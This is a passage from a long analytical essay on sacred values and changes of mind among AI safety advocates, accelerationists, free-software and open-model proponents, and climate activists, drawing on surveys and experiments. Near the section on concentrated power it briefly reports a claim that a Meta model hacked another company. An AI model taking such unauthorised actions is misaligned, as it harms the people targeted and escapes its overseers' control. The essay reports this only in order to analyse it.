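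The founders kept arguing their case. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community is hard to answer because no standard argument or text unites it. A reader who liked the essay reposted it on the effective altruism forum, where another reader objected to its demand for empirical evidence. Some members of the AI safety community were still willing to read and debate the founders' arguments, even though the community had condemned their company.

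The founders now also have something to lose by changing their minds. If they came to fear AI again, they would have to give up a company whose value depends on automating work, and they would disappoint its investors and staff. An AI safety campaigner who suspects that the founders stay optimistic because it pays should be equally suspicious of a charity worker whose salary depends on AI being dangerous.

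### Leaving a job, a movement or a belief

A person can leave an employer, leave a community or give up a belief without doing the other two, so these cases are easy to confuse. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he was worried, so he still believed in the danger when he resigned. Besiroglu and Sevilla had both become more sceptical, but Besiroglu left Epoch and Sevilla stayed.

The former effective altruists in *The soul of EA is in trouble* no longer use that label and may have lost some friends, but their view of the danger from AI has not changed, so they should not be counted as people who stopped believing.

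Others have left effective altruism because it took up AI. In a discussion on *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, an AI safety researcher's forum page, one commenter wrote that the movement had "gone from tuberculosis to transhumanism" and that this was not what they had signed up for, even though they had been interested in advanced AI for at least as long as in effective altruism. In a longer farewell on the same forum, the writer rejects the prediction that human-level AI is near, but also complains about jargon and the movement's response to sexual harassment and racism. The writer still cares about giving to cost-effective charities. One reader who thought the move to AI was right urged the writer to stay.

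These writers felt that the movement had left them. They had not stopped believing that AI would soon be dangerous, and at least the second had never believed it. Their accounts show that people can lose a community by keeping their original view while everyone else changes theirs.

### What makes leaving cheap or expensive

Technical staff in AI safety can leave more easily than members of most causes because other employers want their skills. A former gang member may struggle to find any job, while a safety researcher who stops worrying about the danger can often earn more at an AI company. Because she may gain financially by leaving, she would be biased towards deciding that the danger was small if money were all that mattered.

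Organisers and policy advocates have fewer such offers, especially if they have publicly campaigned against the companies that might hire them. People who share a house with colleagues, as some in the San Francisco Bay Area do, also have more to lose, because if they change their minds they may have to find a new job, home and friends at once.

Concentrated funding adds to the risk. If twenty organisations depend on one large donor, a researcher who offends that donor may have trouble getting work at any of them. Even if the donor never punishes anyone, people will be cautious if they think it might. Open Philanthropy's prizes for its critics should have eased that fear, but a junior employee may reasonably wonder whether she can criticise it as freely as a prize-winner can.

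### Dissent inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies stand to lose most when they become *more* worried about AI. An engineer who decides her employer is endangering the world may have to give up a very high salary, unsold shares and colleagues she likes. If she decides the danger is small, she can keep all of these and stop feeling guilty.

Contracts can also make leaving more expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. He refused to promise. After the terms became public, OpenAI abandoned them and said it would not take back anyone's shares. A charity worker who loses faith in AI safety may find that former friends turn cold, but is unlikely to lose years of past earnings.

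How much an outsider should learn from someone's change of mind depends partly on what that person lost or gained by it. A warning from someone who gave up money to make it is stronger evidence than the same warning from someone who uses it to raise funds, because self-interest is a less likely explanation. The same is true of reassurance from a safety researcher who loses friends by offering it and gains nothing. But people who leave publicly may gain attention and new admirers, so their sacrifice can be smaller than it looks.

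### People who leave quietly

Nearly all these examples come from people who wrote about their views or started a company. Someone who gradually stops worrying, takes a job in another field and no longer goes to the meetings leaves no record. Public cases therefore probably make leaving look more dramatic than it usually is, and they cannot show how many people leave. They also miss anyone who has stopped believing but stays for the salary or the friendships.

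Quiet departures can make a community look more certain than it was. Suppose five members of a group put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and five put it at 10%, for an average of 30%. If three of the doubters leave, the remaining members' average rises to about 39%, although nobody has changed their mind. A newcomer who treats that average as expert opinion would be relying on a number that partly reflects who lost interest and left.

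To correct for this, researchers would have to start with a list of everyone who joined, such as the participants in a training fellowship, and ask them every year about their credences, friendships and income. They would need to put the most effort into tracing people who stopped replying. If what members would lose by leaving biases their beliefs, those with well-paid alternatives and friends outside the field should change their minds more readily in response to the same news than equally worried members without them.

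## Progress, open source and the freedom to build as sacred values

People who oppose restrictions on AI may also hold sacred values, most likely technological progress, open source and the freedom to build. These often go together, but a person can hold one without the others. For example, an investor who wants fast progress may prefer to keep a company's code secret, and a programmer who thinks all code should be open may dislike AI.

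The surveys on the moralisation of AI measured opposition to the technology, not opposition to restricting it, so they don't show whether anyone holds these values sacred. A researcher could instead ask whether governments should leave AI unrestricted however great the harms and however minor the benefits. Essays, licences and laws show how people defend a value in public, but they are weaker evidence that the value is sacred than someone's reaction to being offered more and more to give it up.

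### Progress

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) comes close to declaring progress sacred. He calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do. He calls the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, "deeply immoral". His list of enemies includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics", though he says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

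The murder claim is an argument from consequences, although it sounds absolute. If AI will save lives, even a short delay will lead to some deaths, so someone can object to "any" delay and still be sensitive to quantity. However, someone who counts the lives AI would save must also count the lives it might end, as Fortune (2023) objected at the time. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths. If the delay also lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by an eighth of a percentage point. If it lowered the risk by more than that, someone who opposes delay in order to save lives should accept it, whereas someone who holds progress sacred would still refuse.

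The word "murder" also makes it seem that regulators are sacrificing patients for the sake of bureaucratic caution. That would be a taboo trade-off, and people normally respond to those with outrage. But if AI could both save and end lives, regulators face a tragic trade-off, and most people would want them to think hard about it.

Andreessen doesn't say how dangerous AI would have to be before he would accept a delay. He mostly denies that progress conflicts with anything else people value. He argues that technology raises wages, that free markets guarantee high employment, and that growth is good for the environment. Someone who believes all this never has to refuse a trade-off, because he doesn't think there is one. It would be easier to tell whether Andreessen holds progress sacred if he came to think one of these beliefs was false and had to choose. He praises testing ideas empirically,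 but someone with a sacred value can do that sincerely too. His firm invests in AI, so he has a financial reason to oppose restrictions whether or not he holds progress sacred.

*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is an online movement to speed up technological development. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of its founders, who writes as Beff Jezos, argues that the laws of physics favour forms of matter that capture and use more energy, and that this is why life, intelligence and capitalism arose. He says followers should have "faith" in this process and help it along, in line with the "will of the universe". This is closer than anything in Andreessen's manifesto to the transcendental significance that Tetlock and colleagues include in their definition of a sacred value.

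Beff adds that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life, and he expects intelligence to spread to the stars in other forms. Anyone who takes this literally might not see evidence that AI would replace humanity as evidence of harm. A reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem. The objection is fair, since a natural tendency may be good or bad for people.

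But the notes also contain ordinary practical arguments. Beff thinks that governments control technology badly because they work from crude models of a society too complex to predict, and that markets adapt better because they try many things at once. Evidence about how well regulation works could support or weaken these claims. The grander language may not be entirely serious. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalled that the founders had "decided to troll" effective altruists. The name e/acc plays on their abbreviation, EA.

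### Free software

The moral case for openness is much older than today's AI. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman announced a plan to build an operating system entirely from *free software*, meaning software that its users control. He defines it by four freedoms, starting with "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that a software licence must not forbid any use, even torture.

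Most of Stallman's reasons for opposing licences that restrict how software is used concern consequences. A government that tortures people would ignore the licence, and its courts would dismiss the developer's lawsuit. Other developers would add their own conditions, such as a ban on using their software in meat processing. Users would then have to check the licences of hundreds of components before starting a task, and most would switch to proprietary software. But Stallman also thinks such conditions would be wrong in themselves, because developers should not have that kind of power over users. He compares them to selling a pen with rules about what the buyer may write. Showing that a licence prevented some torture would answer his practical objections but not this one.

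His refusal is narrower than it sounds. He supports laws against fraud, whatever software the fraudster uses, and he says developers don't have to write features that would help with uses they disapprove of. By that reasoning, a developer could decline to teach an AI model how to grow dangerous viruses, but should not release the model under a licence that forbids weapons research.

Stallman also makes trade-offs. He says in *Avoiding Ruinous Compromises* (Stallman, 2008) that the Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind his movement, has made major compromises. It changed the patent terms of its main licence so that large companies would contribute, and it lets nonfree programs use some of its code libraries. But it won't endorse a version of the operating system that includes nonfree programs, although he admits that such programs attract users. He calls a compromise "ruinous"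 if it works against the movement's aims in the long term. That is a strategic judgment about how to win freedom for users, and it doesn't show whether he would trade the freedom itself for anything.

Stallman objects to judging software only by its price and convenience. He argues that people who choose free software because it is convenient will abandon it when something more convenient appears. This resembles the objection to market pricing that Fiske and Tetlock found in families and nations, although Stallman mentions practical advantages as secondary reasons. He invites supporters to refuse nonfree programs as often as they can "or even once", which is less than people usually ask of others when a value is sacred.

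### From free software to open models

The foundation has been stricter about AI licences. Slashdot's *FSF* reports that in January 2025 the foundation told people not to use Meta's Llama 3.1 model because its licence denied users their freedom. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in April 2026 it also condemned as unethical licences that forbid harmful uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. The foundation's summary, which wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*, calls any licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". If such licences are unethical by definition, evidence that they prevent harm could not change that judgement.

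Even so, FOSS Force reports that the foundation accepts there may be valid moral reasons for some nonfree machine-learning systems. It seems to allow no exceptions to its definition of free, but to be more flexible about what people may do.

Other supporters of openness accept restrictions. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes developers who give up freedom 0 to forbid unethical uses of their software, though few projects have adopted such licences. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who worked on "responsible AI" licences at the AI company Hugging Face, defends them as a way for developers to share a model openly when they worry about how others will use it. These people may care a great deal about openness, but they are willing to give up some of it to prevent harm.

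Most models that companies call open are *open-weight*. The company publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, so that anyone can run and alter the model. The company may still keep the training data secret. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the company cannot recall copies they have downloaded.

Meta was the best-known American company to release such models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta also had a commercial motive. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* reports that the company had begun to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Whether Meta gave up openness for safety or for money,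 it treated openness as something it could trade away.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would resume open releases. He gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. On biological and chemical weapons, he wrote that Meta and others should change their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, so he would accept less openness in response to evidence. But this is a weak safeguard for open weights, because by the time somebody has used a model to cause harm, it is too late to withdraw it.

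Zuckerberg adds that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused much trouble with them. Defenders of open models often make a similar argument about *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with textbooks, search engines and other models. Suppose that of 100 people who try to make a toxin each year, two would succeed without the new model and five succeed with it. The release is then responsible for three of the five successes.

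This is cost–benefit reasoning, and it is the right way to judge a single release. It can mislead when companies apply it to one release after another. If each new model makes success 10% more likely than the models already available, no single release looks very dangerous, but ten in a row multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. Someone who argues from marginal risk should also be able to say how much of it would lead them to keep a model closed, because if no amount would, marginal risk is not their real reason.

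Zuckerberg argues that open release makes people safer from cyberattacks because it helps defenders find and repair flaws. He would also give the government early versions of powerful models, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. This concession to safety is designed to avoid restricting or delaying public access.

### The right to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to enact a "right to compute". The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a fundamental right to own and use computing tools from the state constitution's protections for property and free expression.

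Montana's law treats computing as a fundamental right but still allows it to be traded off against other interests. Governments in the state may restrict lawful computing if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The law's examples include stopping fraud, protecting people from deepfakes and preventing nuisances from data centres. Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure must also adopt a risk management policy. The examples don't include biological weapons, but the list is not exhaustive, and preventing an epidemic would surely qualify.

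The legislators made trade-offs in both directions. The bill's original title, recorded in Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025), referred to mandatory shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure, a requirement they replaced with a risk management policy. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature allowed restrictions on computing only for public health or safety, and legislators gave governments more grounds for restrictions by dropping that limit.

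Campaigners for similar laws elsewhere combine principle with practical argument. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, told Ohio legislators that computational freedom is a natural extension of existing rights, not a privilege for government to grant. It also praised the bill's "prudent safeguards" for infrastructure. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* appeals to fundamental rights and also warns of losing ground to China. The New Hampshire bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. Gizmodo points out that these bills were conveniently timed for companies that wanted to build huge data centres.

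A law shows what a coalition was willing to accept, so some supporters of Montana's law may hold the freedom to compute sacred and have compromised to get the bill passed. Even if none of them hold it sacred, the law's wording could still block precautions. A government can easily demonstrate that fraud is a problem, because fraud happens every day, but it would find it much harder to demonstrate the need for a restriction against AI escaping human control, because that has to be prevented before it happens.

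### Firm rules against concentrated power

Defenders of openness and liberty can reply that they hold a strategic rule rather than a sacred value, like the rule against terrorism that Baron and Leshner describe. Governments and companies often have good-sounding reasons for taking more power, and the public may discover too late that the reasons were bad.

Zuckerberg applies this reasoning to superintelligence. He sees control by a few people, institutions or AI systems as the greatest danger, and thinks spreading superintelligence widely would let people check one another's power. He argues that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases unjustly, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

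How good such a rule is depends on how well institutions can tell useful restrictions from harmful ones. Suppose governments propose 100 restrictions on AI. Twenty would each prevent 10 units of harm, and the other 80 would each cause 4 units by entrenching the people in power.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Harm done | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every restriction | 200 | 320 | −120 |
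| Refuse every restriction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review them, accepting 15 useful and 10 harmful ones | 150 | 40 | +110 |

A firm rule of refusing every restriction is better than trusting the government, but an imperfect review is better than either. Montana's test of necessity is an attempt at such a review. If courts using it let through more than five harmful restrictions for every two useful ones, the firm rule would be better. But if one of the 20 useful restrictions would prevent a catastrophe, the firm rule could be disastrous.

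The lawyer example also doesn't carry over to every danger. One lawyer can answer another, but a person can't protect herself from a neighbour's virus by making her own. Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical materials and developing cures faster, which means wide distribution would not be enough by itself. He also concedes that a self-improving AI system might become more powerful than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. His solution is for companies to build enough computing capacity that they can devote most of it to people's own goals.

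Platformer objects that Zuckerberg is turning AI safety into a question of who has power, when the more pressing question is whether anyone can control these systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report a similar reply from Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable than today's models, when one of Meta's own models had recently hacked another company. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open source is important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even if they were fully open.

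Here too, enormous stakes can make calculation look like devotion. Someone who thinks that a permanent AI-backed tyranny would be almost as bad as extinction has ordinary reasons to reject nearly every restriction that might make one more likely. To distinguish this person from someone with a sacred value, a researcher could propose a restriction that would spread power more widely, such as a law that limited the computing power of the three largest AI companies and left everyone else free to build. Someone worried only about concentrated power should find the law attractive, while someone who held progress or the freedom to build sacred would still object. Andreessen counts monopolies and cartels among his enemies, and Zuckerberg runs a company that such a law might cover, so their answers would be informative.

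## Sacred environmental values and climate activism

Environmentalists warn of harm that scientists have forecast, and many also believe nature is worth protecting for its own sake. Researchers have studied environmentalists for decades, so their movement offers the best evidence on how moral devotion and science coexist.

### Refusing to price nature

Economists encountered sacred values when they tried to measure what nature is worth. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe something like a forest and ask people how much they would pay to preserve it. Some people refuse to answer, or say zero even though they clearly care about it. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put these protesters at about 20% of respondents across many studies.

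Frey and Pirscher say that the motives of people who protest in environmental valuation surveys are largely unclear, and that researchers define protest in different ways. We therefore can't conclude that a fifth of the public holds nature sacred. *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (2010) combined 254 samples from 157 studies and found more protest when the proposed payment was an entrance fee. Someone who thinks a forest is beyond price should object to any form of payment, so some protesters probably just dislike entrance fees.

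Analysts still have to decide what to do with the refusals. Suppose 80 people would pay an average of $50 and 20 refuse to name a price. The average is $50 if the analyst leaves out the refusers and $40 if he counts them as zeros, but neither figure represents the refusers' view. In *Preserving Old-Growth Forest Ecosystems*, Booth (1997) argues that cost–benefit pricing is the wrong method if people put ethical values first and old-growth forests are valuable in their own right.

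Protected values can make people's choices more consistent. When Tanner and Medin described the same outcomes of environmental choices in either positive or negative terms, the wording swayed people with few protected values but not those with strong ones. People's actions for nature are less consistent. *Replicating and extending research on sanctification* describes earlier research in which people who saw nature as sacred were more willing to give money to protect it, but no more likely to recycle, share car journeys or volunteer.

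### The Maya forest

Scott Atran, the psychologist Douglas Medin and their colleagues found a case in which people who treated nature as sacred also took good care of it. During the 1990s they compared three groups who farmed the same rainforest in northern Guatemala. The Itza' Maya were native to the area, while the Q'eqchi' Maya had moved there from the highlands and the Spanish-speaking Ladinos from elsewhere in the country. The Itza' farmed in ways that let the forest grow back. The Q'eqchi' did the most damage, and the Ladinos fell in between.

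A standard theory of shared resources would not predict this, because the Q'eqchi' had the strongest community institutions, which should have helped them restrain one another, and the Itza' had few. But the Itza' believed that forest spirits punished people who abused the forest, and Itza' men's views about which plants the spirits valued helped predict which plants the men protected.

The Itza' also knew far more about how the forest worked. They could describe how animals helped plants as well as how plants helped animals, and Ladinos who had learned from them farmed more like them. The Q'eqchi' had sacred places too, but theirs were in the highlands. Three groups are too few to separate the effect of belief in the spirits from that of knowledge. Most plausibly, the Itza' held back out of reverence and knew when to do so because they understood the forest. They could also see the results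 of their farming.

### Cecil the lion

In 2015 a trophy hunter in Zimbabwe killed a lion known as Cecil. Thousands of people gave more than $1 million to WildCRU, the Oxford University research unit that had been studying the lion. For *How Moments Become Movements*, Buhrmester, Burnham and colleagues (2018) surveyed 992 of the donors that winter and reached 160 of them again about six months later.

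By then 38% had given again. The donors had also used the picture measure to rate their fusion with Cecil and with WildCRU. Each extra point of fusion with WildCRU, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of another gift by 1.5, enough to raise a 38% chance to about 48%. Donors felt closer to Cecil than to WildCRU, but the researchers reported the link with further giving only for WildCRU. The result is therefore evidence about loyalty to an organisation, although donors who felt close to WildCRU usually felt close to Cecil too.

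Average fusion with WildCRU rose slightly between the surveys, from 3.05 to 3.26 out of 5. The rise was concentrated among people who kept reflecting on Cecil's death and felt it was central to their lives. However, the study had no comparison group, and WildCRU had been emailing the donors about Cecil. Buhrmester and colleagues also predicted gifts from the average of both fusion scores, so giving again may have made people feel closer to WildCRU, rather than feeling closer leading them to give again.

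### Identity among climate activists

More than a thousand people let the police arrest them during Extinction Rebellion's protests in London in April 2019. In *Scientists as Activists*, Finnerty (2024) considered whether fusion with humanity could explain such sacrifices. Finnerty noted that nobody had yet established a link between fusion and environmental activism, and studied other kinds of identity instead.

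In *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?*, Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2025) have since tested fusion with humanity, though on members of the public. They analysed answers from 2,705 people in the United States, Britain and South Africa. Most watched Vanuatu's climate minister give one of four short speeches, then decided how much of a possible £10 prize to give to a climate charity. All four speeches raised both fusion and donations. The speech about humanity's common ancestors raised fusion the most, but raised no more money than the others. Among people who had not yet heard a speech, fusion accounted for only about 2% of the variation in giving. Fusion with a group as large as humanity may be too weak to make people give up much.

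Activists themselves look more committed. In *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) emailed 160,103 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list and analysed 1,375 responses. Police had arrested 13% of the respondents. Those who had experienced more arrests, fines or surveillance were more willing to break rules again, for instance by blocking a road, even after the researchers accounted for how often they had protested before.

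Believing that the movement would achieve its political aims did not predict willingness to join lawful or rule-breaking protests. This fits Atran's account of devoted actors, who are supposed to act whatever their chances of success. But people were more willing to join both kinds of protest if they thought that protest strengthened the movement or that their own participation made a difference. They apparently did care about results, though more immediate ones than a change in government policy. Fewer than 1% of subscribers took part, and those who did were probably more enthusiastic than the rest.

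Fear of climate change is far more common than activism. In one study reported in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, participants rated the future existential risk from climate change at 4.3 out of 5 on average, but their identity as activists at 2.6. Those who identified more strongly as activists were also more willing to take part in confrontational protest (a correlation of 0.64). Researchers could easily measure fusion at a climate march, as *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* did at demonstrations, where more than 70% of the campaigners surveyed were fused with their own side.

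Bird, Berndsen and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Value Framing and Consensus Increase Commitment to Radical Action*, tried to change how people valued nature. In an experiment with 238 people, some participants read that the environment was valuable in itself and others that it was useful to people. The experiment concerned a disputed mine in Queensland, according to Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026). The first message produced stronger moral conviction, and people with more conviction were more committed to both conventional and radical action. In a second experiment, about animals, conviction predicted action only when participants believed that others shared their values. How far the jihadist supporters in Barcelona would go also depended partly on whether they thought others were with them.

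### Listening to the science

"Listen to the science" was the slogan of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's 2018 protest. *Listen to the science!* reports a 2021 survey of 507 of the movement's activists in Germany. On a scale from 1 (using scientific findings only as a tool) to 10 (deriving their goals from science), they rated themselves 8.5 on average. They were equally firm that the movement should use science accurately, even if inaccuracy would help it succeed.

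The researchers admit that the wording encouraged these answers, since hardly anyone would say in a survey that they favoured inaccuracy. The answers also describe an ideal rather than what people do. Nobody can derive a goal from science alone. An activist can learn from physics how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but not how much a rich country should spend to spare a poor one from it. Activists who think their goals come from science alone may mistake a challenge to their values for a denial of the facts.

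### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Respecting science is easy when scientists support what a movement already wants. Nuclear power is a harder test, because many environmentalists opposed it long before they campaigned on climate change. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, found that nuclear power supplied a growing share of electricity in most scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C.

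Opposing new reactors is weak evidence that someone holds a sacred value, because reactors are expensive and slow to build, and solar power has become very cheap. Those objections hardly apply to a reactor that is already running. If closing it means burning more coal, someone who still wants it closed is probably following a rule against nuclear power rather than trying to limit harm.

Thunberg wrote in 2019 that she personally opposed nuclear power, but that according to the IPCC it could be a small part of the solution. In 2022 she said it would be a mistake for Germany to shut down working reactors and turn to coal. Zion Lights, a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, left the group in 2020 to campaign for nuclear power, and Finland's Green party endorsed it in 2022. Greenpeace remained opposed. Nuclear power has therefore remained open to debate among climate activists, though these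 examples don't show how many changed their minds.

Opponents of nuclear power can also avoid the choice by saying that renewables will replace every reactor, so nobody needs to burn more coal. They may be right, but when Baron and Leshner asked people to resolve conflicts between two protected values, participants tended to feel that such conflicts did not happen in reality. A fair interviewer would ask which option the activist would choose if coal did replace the reactors.

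Solar *geoengineering* would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the researchers called off the flight.

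There are good reasons to fear using solar geoengineering, such as rapid warming if the world ever stopped. Refusing to let anyone study it is closer to treating the idea as taboo, but opponents also have a practical argument that research would give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Christine Merk and her colleagues tested a version of this argument in Germany by telling some people about solar geoengineering and then letting everyone in the experiment buy carbon offsets. Those who were told about it did not buy fewer. This should reassure opponents only slightly, because governments and oil companies may behave differently from people in an experiment.

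### When the worst scenario became less likely

For years, researchers and journalists often described the RCP8.5 scenario as "business as usual". It assumed that the world's coal use would grow several-fold, and it led to four to five degrees of warming by 2100. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the scenario had become increasingly implausible, and that existing policies put the world on course for about three degrees. The IPCC judged in 2021 that such high emissions were unlikely.

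This good news ought to change forecasts. Suppose Helen, a climate activist, had given a 30% chance to warming above four degrees and now gives it 5%. That is a large update, cutting her odds by a factor of eight. She can still reasonably want to end emissions just as fast, because three degrees would do enormous damage and some harms now look worse at a given temperature than scientists once thought. A pollster who asked only about her demands would wrongly conclude that she had ignored the news.

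In 2022 the journalist David Wallace-Wells publicly lowered his climate forecast, writing that the world had cut expected warming almost in half in five years. His book *The Uninhabitable Earth* had relied heavily on high-emission scenarios. He gave part of the credit to political mobilisation, an explanation that makes the good news easier for a movement to accept. Several worried participants in the 2023 study of AI risk likewise lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to pay attention. Nobody seems to have recorded the same climate activists' forecasts before and after 2020, so we don't know how many revised theirs as he did.

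### Climate and AI compared

| | Climate activism | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | Near-universal that people are warming the planet, less on how bad it will get | None on whether AI could cause extinction |
| Feedback | Yearly records of emissions and temperature | Frequent tests of ability, but no direct measure of how close people are to losing control |
| Time scale | Damage that builds over decades | Possibly decisive changes within a few years |
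| Size and social base | Millions of school strikers, and an older core in groups such as Extinction Rebellion | Small protests, with many researchers and policy specialists |
| Technical fixes | Support for renewables, division over nuclear power, suspicion of geoengineering | Research on fixes is a main occupation, though some protesters distrust it |

Scientific agreement limits what climate activists can claim without being challenged. In 2019 the BBC's Andrew Neil asked Lights for the science behind Extinction Rebellion's claim that billions of people would die, and she conceded that scientists disputed it. AI campaigners have no body like the IPCC to constrain or support them. Experts such as Hubinger and Narayanan disagree, so telling the public to listen to the experts settles little, and AI campaigners have to defend their reasoning in more detail. They can also more easily choose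 experts who agree with them.

The Maya research is only partly encouraging for AI safety. The Itza' could correct their mistakes because an overused plot soon looked different from a healthy one. People who hold human survival sacred may be just as careful, but they cannot learn from a series of small failures if a single failure could be fatal. Short-term forecasts help a little, because a forecast about 2028 can be checked much sooner than one about 2100, though it may test only beliefs about how fast AI will develop.

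The climate movement's political troubles seem more likely to carry over to AI safety. Transformer quotes Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who wants to avoid the partisan split over climate change "at all costs". An article published by Resilience (2026) argues that climate groups drove away potential allies by expecting them to agree on other issues, and cites the experience of Rupert Read, who helped launch Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI US says it welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons. This openness may prevent the same mistake, but Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, points out that climate groups at least share the goal of limiting warming. Screenwriters, opponents of data centres and people who fear extinction do not yet share a goal.

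A movement's size matters for devotion as well as influence. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence, Rogers's organisation argued that AI had not yet had a trigger event like those that galvanised earlier movements. Coxon's warning in September 2026 may have been one, and tens of thousands of people then signed up. Researchers could find out whether they will stay by surveying them twice, as Buhrmester and colleagues did with the Cecil the lion donors, but measuring fusion before asking them for anything.

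The climate and AI safety movements have the same argument about technical fixes, though they start from different points. Critics of AI companies' safety research say it makes reckless development look responsible, and opponents of geoengineering similarly say that research excuses pollution. AI campaigners could name in advance the safeguards that would satisfy them, and a climate activist could likewise say what evidence would persuade her to keep a nuclear reactor open.

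## Arguing across camps by appeal to the other side's values

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's moral values instead of one's own. Climate campaigners, for example, often talk about protecting vulnerable people and sharing burdens fairly, which mainly appeals to listeners who already put those values first. For a conservative audience, Stanford PACS (2020) suggests talking instead about national traditions of conservation or keeping sacred places pure.

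Most research on reframing uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In American surveys, liberals put the most weight on care and fairness. Conservatives value those too, but give loyalty, authority and purity more weight than liberals do.

Suppose a campaigner wants a law requiring AI companies to pass an independent safety test before releasing a powerful model. Without changing the proposed law, she works out which values her listeners hold, looks for a true connection between one of those values and the law, and bases her argument on that connection.

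- *For listeners who put fairness first:* "A few companies will collect the profits from these systems, and people who never agreed to the risk will pay if something goes wrong. They deserve the protection of a test."
- *For listeners who put loyalty and authority first:* "Our country doesn't let an airline fly a new plane until inspectors approve it. No company should be able to put itself above the nation's laws by releasing a machine it can't control."

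Neither version contains any evidence about how likely AI is to escape control.

### The original experiments

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published the best-known experiments in 2015. In four of them, people read a short article and then rated their support for a policy from 1 to 5.

| Policy | Reframed article | Comparison article | Audience | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people spread disease | Fairness | Conservatives | 0.38 |
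| High military spending | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Loyalty and authority | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness | Conservatives | 0.58 |
| English as the official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | The history of neckties | Liberals | 0.42 |

The marriage experiment also included a neutral article about skiing. Conservatives who read the loyalty article were 0.52 points more supportive than those who read about skiing, so the reframed argument itself increased their support. The usual fairness argument had no detectable effect on conservatives.

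Half a point is a respectable effect for one article, but the estimates are imprecise. For the Affordable Care Act, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.72. The estimates for "conservatives" are also for someone only one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. Because the samples leaned liberal, that person was only mildly conservative, scoring just under 5 on a seven-point scale where 4 was moderate. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about committed conservatives, let alone people who hold a value sacred.

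In a later review, Feinberg and Willer report that reframing has also worked on subjects such as economic inequality and the environment. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports evidence that it can also turn people against a candidate, though the second of its two experiments, on Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, had mixed results.

### Why people seldom reframe

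Feinberg and Willer also asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance of a $50 bonus for those who succeeded. Only 9% appealed to a distinctively conservative value, and 34% attacked one, for instance by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law. Conservatives did no better at writing for liberals. Willer told Stanford News (2015) that reframing "is not intuitive to people", who tend to give the arguments they themselves believe.

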